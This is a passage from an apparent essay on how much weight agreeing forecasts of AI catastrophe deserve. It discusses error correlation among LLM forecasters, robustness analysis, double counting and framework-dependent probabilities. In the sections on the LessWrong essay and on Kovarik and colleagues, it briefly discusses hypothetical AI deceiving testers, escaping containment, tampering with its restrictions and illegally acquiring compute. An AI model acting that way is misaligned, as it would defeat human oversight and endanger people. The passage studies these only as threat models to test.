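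In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts this reasoning for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it works for many ensembles of models. Moving molecules make the grains jiggle, but a fact about the world doesn't by itself make a model produce a matching result. To explain why two models agree, one has to suppose both that the result is true and that the models can detect it other than by luck. Harris argues that models with incompatible assumptions can't fit this explanation. If the difference between their assumptions matters, at most one model can be right for good reasons, which rules the explanation out. If the difference doesn't matter, both models were bound to give the same result, so the second couldn't have ruled anything out.

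She illustrates this with two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. A second statement from Room B adds no evidence, just as the output of a copied model adds none. Agreement in Room A can be good evidence if nobody has colluded, because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the real witness is among them. Harris argues that Schupbach's account misses this, since the people in Room A can't all be right for good reasons. But her own explanation depends on some assurance that the ensemble includes an adequate model, and Parker found that climate ensembles lack this assurance.

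Harris adds that an investigator who doesn't know which room she is in faces the same difficulty. This seems hasty, because a modeller who replaces a doubtful assumption often doesn't know whether her result will survive. She can assign a probability to the result depending on that assumption, and the new output is evidence about whether it does. Harris is right, though, that removing one artefact doesn't show that the result is true of the world.

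For AI forecasts, the most useful new model may be a near copy of an existing one with a single suspect assumption changed. For example, someone could rebuild one of the two *AI 2027* timeline models without the accelerating curve they share. If the new model gave a similar date, the curve could not be the reason for the original forecast. If it gave a much later date, the agreement between the two models would lose most of its value as evidence.

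## How far AI forecasters err together

Researchers can check whether LLMs share errors about elections, wars and prices, because the outcomes eventually become known. Three studies published between May and July 2026 each used a different measure of how similar LLM forecasters are. The most striking number, a correlation of 0.77, is easy to misread.

### Three models and 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast, then correlated each pair of models' errors across the questions. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, which averages 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically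 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier work that Spiro cites. Spiro concludes that the three LLMs are "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3, though the formula for the effective number of models gives 1.2.

This way of measuring error makes forecasters look more alike than they are. When an improbable event happens, everyone who called it improbable errs in the same direction, even if they all judged the evidence perfectly. Suppose half of a set of questions resolve yes, and two forecasters each flip their own coin on every question to choose between 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86 because both are measured against the same outcomes. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the LLMs reason alike. We also can't use it as the error correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe if error there means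 the gap between a stated probability and the one the evidence justifies. The comparison with humans would help only if the human figures came from the same calculation on similar questions.

The correlation doesn't measure bias common to all the models, which is the shared error that matters most for a single question. It is calculated from how far each error differs from the model's own average error, so adding 10 points to every model's forecast on every question wouldn't change it. Spiro separately reports that GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12 percentage points on average, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. This shared bias is better evidence of a shared mistake than the 0.77 correlation. Much of the error was also avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news, since the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions and the LLMs scored between 0.161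 and 0.183.

### How a less accurate model can improve an ensemble

When an ensemble averages its members' forecasts, its squared error splits exactly into two parts. With n forecasts p₁ to pₙ, their mean p̄ and an outcome y of 1 or 0:

(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the members' average squared error. The term subtracted from it is their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their forecasts from the ensemble's mean. Suppose one model gives an event 80%, another gives it 60%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from the mean of 70%, so the diversity is 0.01. The ensemble's squared error is 0.10 − 0.01, or 0.09, which equals the square of the mean's 30-point error.

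Adding a model can therefore help by lowering the average error or by raising diversity. In the next example, two events happen, and someone who has model A wants to average its forecasts with those of one other model.

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Model B | 85% | 55% | 0.113 |
| Model C | 50% | 80% | 0.145 |
| Average of A and B | 87.5% | 52.5% | 0.121 |
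| Average of A and C | 70% | 65% | 0.106 |

C is the least accurate of the three models, but it is better than B to combine with A because it does well where A does badly. The average of A and C is more accurate than any of the models alone. B is more accurate than C but makes nearly the same errors as A, so averaging it with A corrects few of them.

If all members give the same probability, diversity is zero and the average is exactly as wrong as each of them. Kauk's 241 answers were so close together that averaging them lowered the squared error by only about 0.002 compared with a typical member's. If a catastrophe happened, the average forecast would still have an error of about 0.81 out of a possible 1.

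Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for this effect in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. The models answered 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, which resolved between May and July 2025. The researchers compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. Unlike Spiro's correlation, it doesn't use the outcomes, so it measures how much forecasts differ but not whether the models are wrong together. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those of Grok 4 and the specially trained model differed more from them.

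The researchers then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Teams were scored on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, even though it was the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The order might change on new questions, because these differences are small, the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they report no confidence intervals.

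A larger test had a similar result. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) arranged 70 LLM forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match or beat the strongest model in their group. They found at least one such pair in 11 groups, but only 28% of the 1,121 pairs succeeded, so choosing a successful pair in advance would have been much harder than finding one afterwards. Adding more models didn't reliably help. Teams of three succeeded in 12 groups and teams of five in 11, the same number as pairs.

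The pairs also needed weights fitted to questions with known answers. With a simple average, only 6% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest model. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also scale down the forecasts of models that overestimate together. However, Peng and colleagues found that correcting each model separately couldn't generally explain the gains. For AI catastrophe, there are no known answers to fit the weights to.

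### When models may already know the answer

Researchers often test LLMs on past events, whose outcomes may be in the models' training data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, calls this contamination. It can affect any question whose outcome became public before a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model may then reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it.

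Douven put 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, to 15 LLMs. Eleven of them had training cutoffs late enough that they could have seen the answers to some questions in training, and all eleven were more accurate on those questions than on the rest, by 5 to 26 percentage points. To rule out remembered answers, Douven also scored the models on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. On the original set of 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten cloud-hosted models. On the 94 questions, the gap was 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth.

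Contamination can also make agreement look more reliable than it is. If every model remembers the outcome, they all give nearly the same correct forecast, and a researcher who didn't know about the contamination would conclude that agreement is a sign of accuracy. If only the newer models remember it, contamination instead makes them disagree with older ones. Douven doesn't measure either effect, but Spiro's data suggest that the first could be common. On 154 of Spiro's 568 questions, all three LLMs were right and more than 95% confident, and Spiro flagged these as probably leaked. Without them, the mean error correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. But this filter also removes questions that were simply easy, and it misses leaks that left any of the three models less confident.

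Nobody has published the outcome of an AI catastrophe, so no LLM can have memorized it. Any link between agreement and accuracy that depends on memorized outcomes therefore doesn't apply to this question.

On the clean questions, the simple average of Douven's 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A logistic regression that used the earlier questions to set each model's weight scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose squared errors were less correlated with those of the other 14 (a rank correlation of 0.48), though with only 15 models this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

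Douven warns against treating the formula for squared error as proof that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. Replacing a member changes both the crowd's diversity and its members' average error, and a rise in average error can outweigh a gain in diversity. Adding a model that answers at random could always make an ensemble more diverse. The ensemble benefits from a model that is wrong on different questions from the others but still gives informative answers.

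### LLM crowds since 2024

Much of the interest in LLM ensembles comes from Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 LLMs within two days of each question opening, so no outcome could have been in the training data. The accuracy of the LLMs' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters, though with so few questions the test could have missed a sizeable difference. The LLMs also tended to favour "yes", the direction in which Spiro's newer models were wrong.

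Later studies limit what one can conclude from this. Douven compared the average forecast of his 15 LLMs with Manifold's market price on the date of the models' latest training cutoff and found that the LLMs' Brier score was twice as bad. He sees no conflict with the 2024 result, because the tournament crowd consisted largely of volunteers forecasting separately, while market traders respond to one another and to news. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested forecasts of how new ventures would do and found that an ensemble of all 20 LLMs was less accurate than the best single one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) says that LLM ensembles can come close to human crowds, but that the gains depend on how different the models' errors are. It also cites evidence that models herd less when each gets different information. For forecasts of AI catastrophe,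 that would mean giving each LLM a separate part of the literature and seeing whether the estimates still converge.

Individual models have improved too. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 ForecastBench update, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best LLM and 0.081 for superforecasters. A model has since matched the superforecasters, but one model's accuracy doesn't make an ensemble's errors less alike.

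### Whether models are more accurate when they agree

None of the three studies reports whether errors are smaller on questions where the LLMs agree. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tests this on forecasts of asset prices. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini, grouped into seven "advisors" with different investment approaches, predicted the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over about three months. They did this four times between April and July 2026, giving 928 outcomes. Ramdowar sorted the outcomes by how much the advisors had disagreed and compared the error of their average forecast with the error of predicting no change in price.

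| Disagreement among advisors | Advisors' average error (percentage points) | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisors' errors were half as large when they agreed most as when they agreed least, but so were the errors of a rule that ignored the advisors. The advisors agreed about assets with stable prices, which are easier to forecast and could have been identified from past prices alone. The average error was 7.97 points for the quarter of assets with the most stable prices, lower than for the quarter on which the advisors agreed most.

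Agreement on direction was just as misleading, because its apparent link to accuracy depended on the scoring method. When at least six of the seven advisors predicted the same direction, their average forecast had the right sign 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar scored the most common direction instead of the sign of the average, accuracy in the cases with less agreement rose to 54%, so greater agreement no longer had an advantage.

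The study is limited because all the advisors ran on Gemini, the four forecasting periods overlapped, and Ramdowar is affiliated with the company whose platform produced the forecasts. The advisors also mostly predicted small changes, so their errors were bound to be close to those of the no-change rule. Still, the study shows why a raw link between agreement and accuracy isn't enough. For AI catastrophe, we have nothing like a price history to show whether the question is easy to forecast.

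LLMs can also agree on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. These are questions of fact rather than forecasts, so unpredictable outcomes can't explain the shared errors.

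More capable models may share more of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found this. For forecasts, the explanation could be harmless. As forecasters approach the best possible probability for each event, their forecasts become alike, and the only error left is the unpredictable part, which they all share. That explanation doesn't work for questions of fact, where the best possible answer has no error.

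### People who were wrong about AI in the same direction

Human forecasters have also made shared errors about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

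The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. LLMs scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). According to Longterm Wiki's machine-written summary of the institute's work, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. If those figures are right, averaging the two groups' forecasts would still have produced probabilities that were far too low, and adding more superforecasters or experts would not have fixed that.

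Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology, however. On the 16 technology questions in Spiro's data that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points on average. The three LLMs overestimated it on technology questions by almost exactly the same amount. Spiro suggests that LLMs inherited such errors from human writing. The match on technology fits this explanation, but the full comparison covers only five subject areas, and the crowd underestimated the chance of "yes" on average on the eight technology questions that resolved later.

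So it would be rash to raise every estimate of AI catastrophe just because a panel underestimated test scores. Faster progress may well mean more risk, as many forecasters think, but the tournament's resolved questions didn't test that link. According to the same wiki summary, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The two groups had about the same overall accuracy on the questions that could be scored, so those results don't settle which group to believe about catastrophe.

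### From resolved questions to catastrophe

Researchers could use resolved questions to measure how strongly agreement among models counts as evidence. They could count how often all the models in an ensemble gave a high probability to events that happened, and how often they did so for events that didn't. If all the models gave more than 50% on 60% of the questions that resolved yes and on 30% of those that resolved no, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 2 on questions of that kind. The ratio would already include the effect of their shared errors, so nobody would have to guess the similarity penalty. None of the three 2026 studies reports these counts.

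Applying a ratio measured on ordinary questions to AI catastrophe assumes that the models' errors are related in the same way there. They may be more closely related, because two LLMs asked about an election may know different things about the candidates, whereas on AI catastrophe they probably draw on many of the same arguments, and no outcomes have shown which of those arguments are wrong. The errors could also be less alike than Spiro's 0.77 suggests, because part of that figure comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Questions that resolve within months can't settle which is true. Even an ensemble whose errors nearly cancel over hundreds of such questions could be badly wrong about AI catastrophe, since an average over many questions doesn't limit the shared error on any single one.

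## The case that forecasts add no new evidence

Measuring how models' errors correlate is worthwhile only if their outputs are evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence because the temperature affects the thermometer. Running a catastrophe model involves no new observation of the world. The output follows from the assumptions the user entered, so agreement among models may only reflect what they have in common.

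### Agreement as a fact about models

This dispute began in population biology. In 1966 Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He advised biologists to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify nature in different ways. If the models all give the same result, that result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

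Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised this method in 1993. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes their conclusion that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Like Parker after them, they accept that a shared result must be true if one of the models is true, but they think modellers rarely know that one is. If every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, agreement may reflect the models' shared framework rather than the world.

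Orzack and Sober also asked what would have happened if the data had been different. Suppose two models fit the data well and both imply a result R. If other data would have made us reject both models but not R, then the data didn't test R, and the good fit is no reason to believe it. Similarly, if every structural model of AI catastrophe assumes that capable systems seek power, they may all predict catastrophe because of that assumption, and running them doesn't test it.

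Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that agreement helps scientists find out how far they can understand a system without knowing all its details. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni develop this reply in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes the modeller cares about, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. A result that survives changes to the tractability assumptions is less likely to be an artefact of them.

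Their main example is the economist Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg, though nobody believes this happens. Other economists later replaced the melting goods with ordinary transport costs and changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and industry still clustered under much the same conditions.

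Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that such work reveals only the properties of models. They argue that it can still justify a change of belief about the world, because people trust some assumptions more than others. Suppose a reader gives a 30% probability to the assumption that developers will hand vital systems to AI whose goals they cannot check. A model derives a catastrophe from this, but for convenience it also assumes that there is only one developer. She knows that is false, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the result depends on it. If it doesn't, the main assumption makes catastrophe certain. If it does, she puts catastrophe at 10% given the main assumption. She puts it at 5% if the main assumption is false. Her overall probability is:

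0.3 × (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10%) + 0.7 × 5% = 20%

Someone then proves that the result holds for any number of developers. Her probability should rise to 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 5%, or 33.5%, although she has observed nothing new about AI. If the proof had shown that the result holds only for a single developer, her probability should have fallen to 6.5%.

The proof doesn't make the main assumption any more probable, which limits how much she can learn from it. If she had given that assumption 5% instead of 30%, the same proof would have left her at just under 10%. Orzack and Sober are therefore right that agreement doesn't test the assumptions the models share, but wrong if they mean that it can't rationally change anyone's mind.

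Kuorikoski and colleagues also make the stronger claim that models with different tractability assumptions can count as independent ways of finding out the same thing. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, compares this with weighing yourself. If scales from several manufacturers all show 300 pounds, you probably weigh 300 pounds, because your weight causes each reading and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. Models don't measure anything in this way. They also aren't independent, because even if we already know that a result is true, one model producing it gives us more reason to expect it from another model with the same substantial assumptions.

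Kuorikoski and colleagues had answered earlier critics of their independence claim in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), but Harris finds that answer insufficient. Her objection rules out counting twenty derivations as twenty readings. It doesn't affect the calculation with the developers, which doesn't assume that the models are independent.

### Evidence the reader already has

A related puzzle concerns evidence that someone knew before she considered a hypothesis. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. If she is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | H) = 1 for any hypothesis H that she considers possible. Bayes' theorem then gives:

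P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

So E can't change her confidence in H. Yet scientists often treat known facts as strong support for a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for his theory.

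Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that the puzzle arises because the standard theory describes a logically omniscient reasoner, who already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, and real people don't. Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the known orbit, and this discovery could raise his confidence in the theory. The reader in the developer example also learns a logical fact.

The same reply works for structural models built from public data. A reader may know every input without having worked out what they imply together. Those implications may also count against the model. Someone who finds the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* models plausible may change her mind when she learns that it soon makes the time horizon infinite. But once she has seen the derivation, repeating it only makes her more confident that it contains no mistakes.

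An LLM's stated probability comes without a derivation. If the LLM had weighed the published arguments more carefully than a reader could, the reader might still learn from its answer where those arguments lead. In Kauk's study, however, extra reasoning barely changed the estimates. That is weak evidence that the LLMs weren't working out their answers when asked, though the estimates could still reflect conclusions from careful reasoning in the training data.

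The risk of double counting is greatest when an LLM repeats something the reader has already read. Suppose a survey of experts has a 60% chance of giving an alarming result if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if none is. The survey is alarming, so a reader who had put the probability of catastrophe at 10% raises it to 18.2%. She then asks an LLM, which also gives an alarming answer. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the LLM is just repeating the survey and a 10% chance that its answer is based on separate evidence, is independent of the survey and is equally reliable.

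Because she already knows the survey result, she has to calculate how probable the LLM's answer is given that result. The probability is 96% (0.9 + 0.1 × 60%) if a catastrophe is coming and 93% (0.9 + 0.1 × 30%) if none is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.03, and her probability of catastrophe rises only to 18.7%. If she treated the answer as new evidence with a ratio of 2, it would rise to 31%.

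For someone who has never heard of the survey, the same answer does have a ratio of 2, because it passes on the survey's evidence. The weight of an LLM's forecast as evidence therefore depends on what the reader already knows, so the same forecast can be useful to a newcomer and nearly worthless to an expert.

A reassuring answer would be more informative, since the LLM couldn't have copied it from the survey. The probability of such an answer would be 0.1 × 40%, or 4%, given catastrophe, and 0.1 × 70%, or 7%, given none, so our reader's estimate would fall from 18.2% to about 11.3%. About a fifth of the explanations in Kauk's ensemble mention surveys, experts or forecasters, so an LLM that departs from the published figures for good reasons would be more informative than another that matches them.

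Human forecasts can also repeat one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts because nobody could check those forecasts against outcomes. Participants in a future tournament could start from the medians the institute has published and make only small adjustments. Their forecasts might then move closer together even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

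### Rival frameworks and the same history

Even if the models contain new information, that information may not help anyone choose between views that fit all the evidence so far. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in February 2026, argues that the probability of AI catastrophe isn't canonical. It defines a canonical probability as one that stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth is canonical, even though nobody has watched such an impact, because routine observations of the asteroid's orbit move every reasonable framework towards the same estimate.

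The essay contrasts two analogies for building advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that such AI is likely to kill everyone, compares it to an approaching asteroid. The essay uses both men as illustrations and doesn't claim to represent all their views. Both frameworks are compatible with the history of AI so far. Another year without a catastrophe fits a model in which disaster comes later and one in which it never comes, so the likelihood ratio between them stays near 1 and people keep roughly the odds they started with.

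The essay argues that averaging over many models does not avoid the choice of a framework, because the weights in the average also depend on the framework. It treats a framework as a programming language in which people write their explanations. In algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of descriptions, each extra bit in a description halves its prior probability. Yudkowsky's language might describe deception by AI in far fewer words than institutions that keep AI safe, and Bostrom's might do the opposite.

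Suppose one group of models puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and another puts it at 2%. If a framework describes the high-risk group in three fewer bits, it gives that group 2³ = 8 times as much weight. The weighted average is (8/9) × 60% + (1/9) × 2%, or 53.6%. A framework that reverses the weights gives 8.4%. The table shows how this gap changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | High-risk framework | Low-risk framework | Gap in points |
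|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit advantage | 53.6% | 8.4% | 45 |
| Ten-bit advantage | 59.9% | 2.1% | 58 |
| Three bits, plus a group of moderate models at 20% that both frameworks describe briefly | 37.8% | 13.9% | 24 |
| Three bits, plus evidence that favours the high-risk group 64 to 1 | 59.9% | 53.6% | 6 |

The essay is right that averaging doesn't remove the framework's influence. Pooling the answers of LLMs that learned from text in which one framework dominates doesn't remove it either. The essay also acknowledges that the disagreement is limited, because any explanation in one language can be translated into the other by adding a fixed number of bits. When that number is small, the frameworks can't disagree much.

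The size of the gap in practice depends on two of the essay's assumptions. The first is that changing the framework reverses which whole groups of models are simple. In the table, moderate models that are simple in both frameworks cut the gap almost in half. The second is that the evidence barely separates the groups. Evidence of 64 to 1 would shrink the gap from 45 points to 6, and nobody has shown that the evidence from the history of AI is as weak as the essay assumes.

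A commenter disputed this second assumption with an analogy. If aliens on a planet that had never been hit by a meteor saw a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could use physics and geology to estimate the chance of extinction. The commenter argued that the world likewise already contains a great deal of information about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. People who argue about AI doom rely on claims about all three, and an ideal reasoner could examine those claims without waiting for a catastrophe.

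The author answered that the aliens know the mechanism and need only measure it, whereas people disagree about what mechanism would produce an AI catastrophe. More data won't help unless the rival views predict different data, and unlimited computing power can't replace observations that don't exist. The author conceded that some frameworks predict parts of history more accurately than others, but replied that models are modular. Someone whose framework predicted something badly can replace the faulty component with the rival framework's better one and keep the same forecast about catastrophe. Both frameworks then predict the past equally well.

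The distinction between more data and data that favors one framework over another is sound, but the reply about modular models fails because a framework's earlier, worse prediction still counts against it after it borrows a better component. Suppose framework A gives a 60% chance that AI systems will start deceiving their testers, and framework B gives 20%. B's 20% is an average over its possible versions, of which a quarter (by weight) give 60% and the rest give about 6.7%. If the deception happens, the versions that gave 60% rise to three quarters of B's weight. B's later predictions are then much closer to A's, but the odds of B relative to A have fallen by a factor of three. The odds would have stayed the same only if both frameworks had given the deception the same probability.

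The essay argues separately that the same news can move two frameworks' risk estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws. The estimate under Yudkowsky's framework might rise because the discovery suggests that capabilities are outrunning control, while the estimate under Bostrom's might fall because the discovery is a warning that prompts regulation. The gap between the estimates then moves like a random walk, sometimes widening and sometimes narrowing.

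How serious this is depends on how often news widens the gap, which the essay doesn't measure. If every piece of news widens or narrows the gap by one step, a gap of six steps takes 30 pieces of news to close on average when 40% of them widen it, and 300 when 49% do. If more than half widen it, the gap may never close. But in the security example, the frameworks can also make different predictions about observable events. If one predicts that the discovery will lead to strict regulation and the other doesn't, what governments do next is evidence about which is right.

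The essay also discusses the definition of catastrophe. A "permanent loss" of humanity's potential means that humanity never recovers it, and no simulation of finite length can confirm that. A program that labels simulated futures as doom or not doom will therefore mislabel some of them. Making the definition more precise requires choices that neither data nor computation can settle, so the labels again depend on the framework.

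This holds for Kauk's question about permanent disempowerment but not for AIRO's, which has a fixed death toll and end date. Even for Kauk's question, the proof shows only that a program must mislabel some futures. Those futures may be too improbable to change the estimate much.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe and on which way it should change their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human help. If such events can be found, the likelihood ratio doesn't have to stay near 1, and forecasts can become canonical before any catastrophe happens. Forecasters haven't found such agreement easy so far. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although they had money to gain from persuading others,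 and a follow-up study traced many of their disagreements to broad differences in worldview. These findings fit the essay's account, but stubbornness could also explain why so few changed their minds.

### What an informative model would need to include

A structural model could help settle such disagreements if it included the disputed mechanism. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* what such a model would require. They study the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true.

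They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice points her rocket at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. An inaccurate model can still help settle their argument, but only if its Moon moves. Twenty models with a fixed Moon would all agree with Alice, but their agreement would be irrelevant to Bob's objection.

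The argument for extinction that Kovarik and colleagues examine is that people can't specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would take apart its surroundings for resources, that humans need those surroundings to survive, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. A model that could test this argument would have to meet the following conditions:

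- Things that people value, such as being happy or alive, are not basic building blocks of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" doesn't qualify.
- The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one possible way around its restrictions. It might act through other agents, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or use effects that its designers don't know about.

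The modellers also need to have tried to represent reality fairly accurately. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find a strategy for the AI and show that it is close to the best one. Simple games allow this but tend to fail the other conditions, while the real world meets those conditions but is far too complicated. Experiments might avoid that problem, but they could require building the powerful AI whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

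Barrett and Baum's fault tree is an example of what this standard rules out. The tree includes containment failure as a condition, but the user has to supply its probability. The tree can therefore show how much the total risk depends on containment, but it can't test the claim that a powerful AI would escape. Agreement among several such trees wouldn't test it either.

The conditions apply only to models that test one argument about extremely powerful AI acting on the wrong goal. They don't cover deliberate misuse. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers could study parts of the problem separately with simpler models. For example, an experiment on whether AI systems tamper with restrictions could change how likely extinction seems, even though it wouldn't prove that extinction follows.

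### Whether the estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI because forecasters cannot justify them to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there is no similar record for AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. The 75th-percentile AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's figure.

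A good track record on other questions wouldn't show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. A forecaster could therefore greatly overstate tiny risks and still have an excellent score.

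The number is so large because ordinary questions far outnumber the rare ones. A test made up only of one-in-a-million events would be much quicker. If the forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand independent events of this kind, and those forecasts were accurate, about ten of the events should happen, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000. So a test can catch people who exaggerate small risks. But passing it would not establish that a forecaster's skill carries over to AI catastrophe, which is the more important objection.

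Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of the risk are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They add that such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

A reader of their essay gave the best reply, which is that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader added that governments should also want policies that work well if the risk is high. This shows that ignoring the forecasts is not a neutral choice, though it doesn't make them any better. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worth the cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that compares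 costs and benefits and rejects the restriction is acting as if the probability is below 1%, even if it refuses to state a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, because a liberal state shouldn't do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is about the use of state power, so someone could accept it and still think a catastrophe is likely. They don't object to academic forecasting and accept that it may help private decision-makers, so our reader could change her own estimate without contradicting their argument.

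Their doubt about models still affects her. Bostrom has argued that anyone assessing a risk must allow for the chance that the assessment is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, but point out that no model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were. She has to estimate both herself, even if all twenty models agree.

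## The catchall alternative and why its likelihood is disputed

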